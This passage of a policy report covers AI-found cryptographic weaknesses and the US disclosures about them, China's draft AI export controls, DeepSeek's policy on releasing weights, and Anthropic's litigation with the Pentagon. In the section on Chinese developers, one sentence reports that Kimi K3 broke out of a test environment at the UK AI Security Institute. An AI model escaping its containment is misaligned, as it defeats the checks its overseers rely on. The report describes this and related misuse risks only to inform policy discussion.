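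The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that breaking today's post-quantum standards this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports. The group also expected someone to improve the attack. Anthropic had shown drafts to several of the panel's members, but outsiders could check both the papers and the panel's conclusion.

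Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the two standards efficient. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that pattern. In July, Anthropic had also published attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme not yet deployed, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It said no software in use would have to change.

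### The December statements

The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic later confirmed were different because they affected encryption already in use. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about them. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that, according to the statement, American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but the agencies and companies had together concluded there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not identify the cryptography. They expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain access to similar AI capabilities eventually.

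The same day, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its guidance told them to find and remove several algorithms, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken or weakened these algorithms, and that none is currently approved for such networks anyway. The list therefore doesn't show what the AI models found.

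A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said more about the reason in a post quoted by Arab News: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he could not yet give all the details.

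In their statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the agencies had been referring to their discoveries. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

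This last measure restricts an AI capability as well as information. A university cryptographer who asks Claude or ChatGPT to help test a common cipher may now get a refusal, while researchers inside the companies can continue such work. The companies did not say how they would distinguish legitimate research from an attack, or whether outside researchers could apply for an exemption.

### A reported request to stop

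The public knows about a further restriction only from press reports. According to LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research and limit later work to small teams in close contact with the agency. The Financial Times published a similar report, which said the request came before the public rumours and linked it to a discovery other than the lattice result, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

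Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about this. The two companies did not mention any request in their joint statement, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as an apparent sign that the companies' tests were continuing. Citing Goldwasser may also have been a polite public answer to the NSA.

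If the reports are accurate, the NSA asked for a pause in the research itself, which is more than it asked for under the voluntary procedure of 1981, when it reviewed finished papers and authors could ignore its advice. The request could also have had more effect, because the NSA would need to persuade only the few organisations with models this capable. But as the companies pointed out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

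### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

People who find flaws in software usually follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software. The maintainer then writes and distributes a fix while both sides keep the flaw secret, often for about 90 days. After that, one or both of them publish the details, so that users understand why they need the fix and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. The deadline also discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report.

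Anthropic followed this procedure for the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic announced the model in April, so the company published cryptographic hashes and promised to release the details once fixes were available.

The December findings also began with prompt private reports, but the rest of the procedure fits them badly. A browser's maintainer can send a repair to every user, whereas a flaw in the mathematics of encryption affects every product that relies on it, and the repair is to replace the algorithm. NIST can recommend a substitute, but banks, phone makers and government departments must each install it. MeriTalk reports a security company's warning that this can take years where individual applications and devices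 have their own cryptography built in. Too many organisations need to act for anyone to brief them all and still keep the flaw secret.

Unlike most software fixes, switching to new encryption may also leave some of the harm in place. It protects only messages sent after the switch, so if a weakness lets someone read stored messages, an intelligence service could still use it on messages it has already collected. Nobody has said whether these weaknesses expose stored messages. If they do, officials could argue for secrecy long after every important system has switched.

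Researchers can promise to keep the discoveries secret, but the AI models they worked with, or a rival's models, might produce the same results for anyone who asks the right question. Keeping the secret therefore means restricting the models too, which explains the new safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory could soon find them too.

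The companies have not promised a publication date. According to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026), Prince said the researchers had given industry time to act before any techniques became public. This implies that someone expects to publish them eventually. But without a deadline, slow companies feel less pressure to switch, and outsiders can't tell when secrecy has lasted longer than planned.

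### What the public learned, and who decided

| Information | What the public knows | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| That AI companies found weaknesses in current encryption | Announced on 2 December | The three agencies, after consulting the companies |
| Which companies | OpenAI and Anthropic named themselves on 5 December | The two companies, after consulting officials |
| The affected algorithms | Withheld, except that NIST's post-quantum standards are not among them | The agencies and the companies each chose not to name them |
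| The methods | Withheld | The two companies, after consulting officials |
| When the discoveries happened | "In recent months" | The two companies, after consulting officials |
| Which models | Unreleased ones, without names | The two companies, after consulting officials |
| When the details will appear | No date | Unknown |

The phrase "after consulting officials" leaves unclear who controlled the contents of each signed announcement. The companies may have decided everything themselves and kept the government informed, or officials may have removed sentences that the companies wanted to publish. In their statement, the companies cited no legal order and did not say whose view prevailed when they and the officials disagreed.

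### Acting on a warning without the details

A hospital can replace the encryption on its patient records without knowing how an attack works, as long as it knows which standard to adopt. NIST had published one before the warning. The replacement uses different mathematics from the affected kind, so the instruction to switch makes sense whichever current algorithm has the weakness. This fits the National Research Council's 1996 finding that classified details matter for specific decisions but not particularly for the general direction of policy.

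The missing details matter more when an organisation has to decide what to replace first. A bank might use one algorithm for its website and another for payments, and if it can afford to replace only one this year, it can't tell which is more urgent. The NSA's guidance suggests that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap. The Cryptography Incident Review Group had also recommended combining schemes built on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. A system that combines schemes can survive the failure of one of them.

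### Rumour, mixed messages and a market fall

Speculation began before any official spoke. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about a forthcoming breakthrough in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, and said it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted an unexplained link to the review group's new website, then had to add that the post was not an announcement. The Tech Portal reports that experts quoted by CNN complained of undue panic online and in boardrooms. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft of the research, asked why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people about cryptocurrencies.

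That reassurance concerned the lattice papers. Two days after the papers appeared, the agencies warned about encryption in current use, and many readers could not tell whether the warning concerned the same research. Matishak and Martin wrote that this was unclear, and ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) presented the official advisory as following Anthropic's publication. OpenAI and Anthropic settled the question on 5 December by saying that the warning and the papers were unrelated. That fact seems unlikely to have helped an attacker, so the agencies could probably have included it in their first announcement and avoided three days of confusion.

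Officials also used very different language on the same day. The NSA called the AI discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat", while its joint statement with the other agencies ruled out an immediate and widespread one. Both can be true, because a serious danger can be years away, but a reader who saw only the first statement would have been alarmed and one who saw only the second would have been reassured. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

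Investors reacted more strongly than the experts. Bitcoin fell by as much as 15 per cent on 3 December, and digital tokens together lost about $170 billion in 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. LB.ua reported that shares in Strategy, the largest corporate owner of bitcoin, fell 13 per cent. LB.ua also noted that most major cryptocurrencies depend on elliptic-curve algorithms, a family of public-key methods that the NSA's guidance listed for replacement.

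The warning was only one cause of bitcoin's fall. Investors were already avoiding risk because they expected higher interest rates, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), and bitcoin had been falling since its peak in October 2025. Some of the reaction to the warning may also have been justified, since replacing a currency's cryptography is costly. Full disclosure might have caused a larger or smaller fall, depending on the details.

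Governments spent the following days reassuring the public. On 3 December a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that "this isn't an attack" and that no data had been compromised. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told the Financial Times that there was no immediate danger, but confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid". His confirmation is the most useful outside support for the findings, though he also published no evidence. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that Axios regarded the companies' statement of 5 December as another attempt to ease fears and coordinate the message.

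### The case for delay

These drawbacks are small compared with the harm that publishing a working method early could do. Almost everyone still uses the older encryption, and an attacker could begin as soon as the method appeared, while defenders would need months or years to replace their systems. Even naming the algorithm could help attackers, because a foreign laboratory could then direct its own models at one problem instead of dozens. The government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* had a similar effect in 1979 by confirming that an amateur's account of the hydrogen bomb was substantially right.

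Delaying disclosure also creates security risks. At least two companies now have the methods on their computers, and CBS News notes that thieves might steal them. Secrecy also keeps most cryptographers from checking whether the attacks extend further than their discoverers think, including to the post-quantum standards now being adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves wrote that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, but outside researchers can't make those attempts with a method they haven't seen.

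Confidential review by outsiders would reduce this problem without making the method public. Cloudflare and the British government know something about the findings, but neither has published an assessment explaining what it examined. The accord both developers signed in September provides for independent audits of a company's controls, which is different from checking an attack on encryption.

On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers appeared, House Democrats James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing with OpenAI, Anthropic and federal officials, MeriTalk reports. They wanted to know whether advanced models might break encryption and what agencies needed to protect their networks. They addressed the request to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee and could convene the briefing.

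## China's draft export ban and DeepSeek's release policy

American restrictions on AI models achieve less if a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a comparable model for anyone to download. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their strongest models. In October 2026, however, the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI tools for cyberattacks and requiring a licence to export the technology behind the country's most advanced language models. In December DeepSeek, a developer known for its open weights, published the conditions under which it would keep a model's weights private.

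### How the export catalogue works

China lists the technologies it controls in a public document, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The government first published it in 2001 and has revised it several times, including in July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. Under the Foreign Trade Law, the Commerce Ministry draws up the catalogue with other departments. The ministry issues revisions jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology.

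Companies cannot export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. They can export anything else after registering the contract. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) describes two rounds of approval for restricted technology. The exporter needs a letter from the authorities before negotiating with a foreign customer, then a final permit before transferring anything. Transfers through investment and patents count as exports, and transfers abroad within one company can also count.

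A general rule like this can affect one company in particular. In August 2020, the ministry added technology for personalised content recommendations to its export control list. At the time, the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance, a Beijing company, to sell the American operations of its video app TikTok. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor, as saying ByteDance should seriously consider whether to halt its sale talks.

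Officials said they had consulted industry, academics and the public before the 2025 revision. According to the official notice, the final version took effect the day they published it.

### What the draft would ban or license

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, covering AI, solar power and biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 23 on AI, of which six would be bans and 17 would require licences. These are the main AI entries that bear on dangerous capabilities and on large models:

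| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| AI tools that carry out network attacks, or generate and mutate malicious code, where the targets include critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence | Ban |
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law | Ban |
| AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, above certain technical criteria | Licence |
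| Models trained on "important data", a broader class of security-related information, with some exceptions | Licence |
| The core technology of large models that pass a size or performance threshold | Licence |

Mutating malicious code means rewriting it so that security software no longer recognises it. The Commerce Ministry said in answers to reporters, reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家, that such tools could help attack sensitive systems and could threaten national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. Tools that find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use them too.

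It is clear how the ban would apply to a program built for attacks, but less clear for a general model that can also write malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest the classification may depend on whether a technology is specifically or mainly aimed at sensitive systems. The ban would cover only exports, so it would not itself stop anyone from building or using an attack tool inside China.

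### "World-leading" models

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions. Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines each condition:

- **Training with at least 10^26 computing operations.** This is the figure in California's SB 53. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached it, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
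- **At least two trillion parameters.** Epoch listed four Chinese models above this size, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **A "global leading" level of capability.** A model meets this condition if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The parameter threshold covers models that the computing threshold misses. Many Chinese developers are short of computing power and build models that use only a small part of their network for each request. These models can be very large without needing an exceptional amount of computing to train. But developers choose the number of parameters, so a company could avoid the rule by staying just under two trillion.

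Officials would have the most discretion over the third condition, because the draft doesn't name the rankings that count. Evaluators use different tests and often disagree, and "other qualities" could cover almost anything. Read literally, the condition might require a company to get a licence because its model ranked tenth in the world for safety. A developer can't be sure in advance whether officials will call its model world-leading, whereas it can count the model's parameters itself.

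The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents training on important data and the two-trillion-parameter threshold as parts of a single test. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate grounds for control. Under their reading, a much smaller model could need a licence because of its training data. The draft would exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the developer met several safety conditions, or if the data were lawfully public.

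### Use, transfer and open weights

The ministry also addressed whether using a model from abroad counts as exporting it, a question that Lutnick's June order had left lawyers to argue about. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a German company sends requests to a restricted model over the internet and receives answers, the Chinese developer would not need a licence for the model. It would need one to deliver the weights for the company to run in Germany. Putting the model on the developer's own cloud servers abroad would also be an export, but it could qualify for an automatic licence.

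Despite the licence requirement, the draft would not forbid open weights. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies that publish AI technology as open source would get automatic licences. The ministry said it would grant these almost as soon as a company reported the export. A banned attack tool presumably could not get an automatic licence, since its export could not be licensed at all. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on any of these concessions until the final rules appear.

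The exemption for internet access makes sense on security grounds, because the model stays on servers that the developer controls. It also protects commercial secrets, because foreign customers can pay to use the model without obtaining its design. The "world-leading" condition looks more commercial, since a model can meet it by being popular or cheap to train. ChinaTalk argues that many recent additions to the catalogue covered technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. The solar entries in the same draft fit that pattern, although the ministry justified them on security grounds too. The draft probably serves both security and commercial purposes, and the attack-tool ban is the strongest support for the ministry's stated concern about misuse.

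### A draft with one rule already in force

The public could comment from 16 October to 15 November on the list of technologies, the technical thresholds and the concessions. The ministry said it had already consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies. Two days after the comment period ended, Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson still described the rule as a draft, and the ministries are not known to have issued a final version since.

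One requirement took effect without waiting for comments on the draft. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies with the ministry before making them, and to register exports already under way. They must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that imposed such a duty alongside a draft.

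The duty covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its owner to a foreign company. The ministry can add other situations "by notice or other means". That wording does not require the ministry to publish the notice, so it could conceivably tell one company about a duty that the company's competitors do not know about.

### What Chinese developers changed

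Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were weaker at cyber offense and better at cyber defense. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights.

Outsiders can confirm that Alibaba has not published the weights. The reductions in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are harder to check because the report states them as fact without quoting a company announcement or a test against earlier versions. At an event in Hong Kong, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm. His remark suggests a motive for the changes to Hy4, but he was speaking about models in general.

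The link to the government is an inference from timing. Ding and Anderson wrote that the changes followed a series of official "signals", including the export draft and an early November announcement that the state planning agency was speeding up work on safety standards. There is no documented case of an official asking a company to alter or withhold a model.

The draft export ban is a better explanation for the weaker cyber functions than for Alibaba's decision on Qwen. A developer could remove offensive functions so that officials would not treat its model as a banned attack tool. But Alibaba could have expected an automatic licence for open weights, and ChinaTalk thought the exemption for public technology would encourage companies to publish large models before the final rule. Alibaba may have expected stricter treatment in practice, or wanted customers to pay for access.

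Developers also had their own safety reasons. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft.

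Users can leave out a filter when they run an open-weight model, so weakening the model itself matters more. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but not perfect. A user could still try to teach the model the missing material. Ding and Anderson do not say whether Tencent or Moonshot used this method.

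### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, published on 3 December, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek assigns each model a level in each of these areas by comparing it with other developers' models. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore be at the highest level for cyberattacks.

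| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them after its ordinary checks |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's most advanced models | An analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", strict measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, and explicit approval. DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
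| L3 | At or above the level of the world's most advanced models | The red-line analysis must show an adequate safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the margin is the distance between those lines and the risk that remains after its precautions. If DeepSeek can't show an adequate margin, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek approves online access and downloads separately. The company could therefore sell access to an L3 model through its website while keeping the weights private.

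Before releasing a model for public download, DeepSeek tests it without the protections used in its online service, since a downloaded copy can run without them. The test may still understate the danger, because users can also retrain the model.

DeepSeek sets a model's level by comparing it with the open-weight models already available. Suppose a new DeepSeek model is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model, which puts it at L2. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and faces fewer conditions, although its abilities haven't changed. The argument for this approach is that an attacker gains little from a model weaker than one that anybody can already download. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's thresholds, by contrast, depend on what a model can do,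 regardless of what other developers have released.

If second-hand accounts are right, the policy is a retreat from an earlier promise. According to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company would open even its most powerful models. DeepSeek says it still supports open weights, and it has not named any model it plans to withhold. But its policy on L3 models is stricter than the government's draft, which would automatically license open-source releases.

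### Who checks the safety margin

DeepSeek has assigned its own AI ethics committee to supervise and enforce the policy. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the committee will have at least seven members and may include outside experts, though the policy doesn't require any. DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year.

DeepSeek also has not promised to publish its safety margin, meaning how close it thinks a model comes to a red line. The policy requires only an internal record, so outsiders may see that DeepSeek has published a model's weights without learning the margin. They would also have trouble recalculating it. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing.

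South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had already run such tests internally, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce the results. Actualno cites an October 2026 count in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Many of the 857 may have been small or minor versions that needed little testing, so the figure is less informative about the most capable ones.

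DeepSeek's new policy gives outsiders a standard to cite. If the company publishes the weights of a model that matches the world's best at cyberattacks, a journalist can ask who the committee's members were and whether they found an adequate margin. DeepSeek could decline to answer, and the policy gives nobody outside the company a way to force it to.

### The draft and the American order

The Chinese ministries gave companies the draft text and a month to object before the bans and licences took effect. In June, by contrast, Anthropic received an order in a private letter that took effect immediately, and the US Commerce Department has never published the criterion behind it. The Chinese draft would also let foreigners keep using restricted models over the internet, whereas the American order cut off all foreign users.

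Companies had more ways to contest the American order, once it was issued, than the Chinese draft. Anthropic disclosed the order within hours and disputed the evidence, a customer sued, and members of Congress questioned the official in charge. In China, comments went to the two ministries that had written the draft, and the Commerce Ministry, in its answers to reporters, did not promise to publish them. It told companies that had trouble with registration to consult the same two ministries. In Bovens's terms, this was consultation rather than accountability. No Chinese developer is known to have objected publicly.

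A draft rule for a whole industry is naturally more open than an emergency order to one company, so this comparison makes China look somewhat more open than a comparison of similar measures would. The United States has also published general rules on AI exports. It issued one with the same threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2025 and withdrew it that May.

The Chinese government has also made decisions about individual companies. In December 2025, the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Ministry examined the deal, and a security review led by the state planning agency then forced the companies to reverse it. The October 2026 registration rule would require a company to report a similar transfer of control to the Commerce Ministry in advance if it involved a listed technology.

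## What a developer's public statement changes

The public learned of the June export order from Anthropic and of the limits on GPT-5.6 from OpenAI. A developer that speaks up can expose a decision that officials would have left unexplained, but it risks angering the people who decide what it may sell. This had happened to Anthropic in February 2026, when it publicly refused to let the US military use its models without limits and the government responded by banning it from federal work. The resulting lawsuits are the best evidence so far of what such a statement can achieve and how it can hurt the developer.

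### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history, most of which neither side disputes. The military had looser terms of use than ordinary customers. It could use Claude in offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding each attack. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it relied on the contract to enforce these limits.

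In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

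Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations. There is a democratic argument for his position, since elected officials, unlike Anthropic, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. But a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can usually buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

### The statement and the reprisals

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new terms. He said he would otherwise label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

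Amodei replied in public on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the government and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The government then took three steps:

- On the afternoon of 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out.
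- A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two supply-chain statutes. Anthropic received them the next day.

Some agencies cut off access to Claude within hours. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

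### The ruling on speech

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures while she considered the case, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to prove that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

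Government lawyers argued that the case concerned contract terms and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, because the limits on military use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people from speaking. Lin relied largely on what officials had written to assess their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

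The government's main reply was that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without recording any concern, and that the private emails had stayed respectful. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public.

Hegseth's ultimatum is better evidence for the government than Lin's account suggests. He threatened both the designation and the wider ban two days before Amodei's statement of 26 February, and linked them to the contract terms. The statement therefore cannot have been the only cause of what followed. But the public argument had started earlier, with an essay Amodei posted in January and press reports about the negotiations. Publicity probably played some part, since Michael himself referred to the press.

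The government also has more freedom to react to its employees' and contractors' speech than to other citizens' speech. Lin held that this did not help Hegseth, because he had tried to stop private companies from dealing with each other, which goes well beyond a customer's power over its own contracts. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test. In her view, officials could hardly have feared sabotage if they were still negotiating a contract with the company and later discussed working with it on its Mythos model.

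Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, filed a brief for the government in the parallel case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin expressly allowed, but a weaker reason to stop unrelated agencies from using Claude for office work.

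### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and hear objections before it takes away a legal right. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement, but Anthropic had also lost its right to be considered for federal contracts. It learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

According to his memo, Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, so officials had time to hear from the company first.

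The mistake about access shows why a restricted company should get a chance to reply. Anthropic could have corrected it in a short meeting, but it took a lawsuit. Emergencies can justify acting first and listening afterwards, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but Lin found no comparable urgency here. She relied partly on an 18 August decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which held that Hesai was entitled to a similar chance to reply before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company.

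### The supply-chain statute

Congress passed the law now known as Section 3252 because it feared that foreign agents or other enemies would tamper with military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin held that this definition covers hidden attacks, not a supplier that states its conditions openly.

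Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that protect against misuse. The statute required him to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He asserted that none was available without any analysis, and he sent six identical letters to congressional committees that left out the alternatives he had considered. Pentagon rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Because he wrote it on the first working day after Hegseth had announced the result, Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

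The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. It argued that people should not have taken his post literally, but Lin noted that several law firms had already warned their clients about it.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had mentioned some procurement laws only in passing and breaking a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She ruled for agencies that had done nothing against Anthropic, such as the Social Security Administration. She also dismissed one claim against five other agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, because they had not taken final action.

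### The parallel case in Washington

Lin's ruling covered only one of Hegseth's two designations. The other rested on Section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit could review that designation. After Lin's first order in March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

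In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in AI purchases during an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

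| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns hostile acts | No |
| Was this retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No | The majority rejected the claim |
| Result | Designation cancelled and the wider bans blocked | Designation stands |

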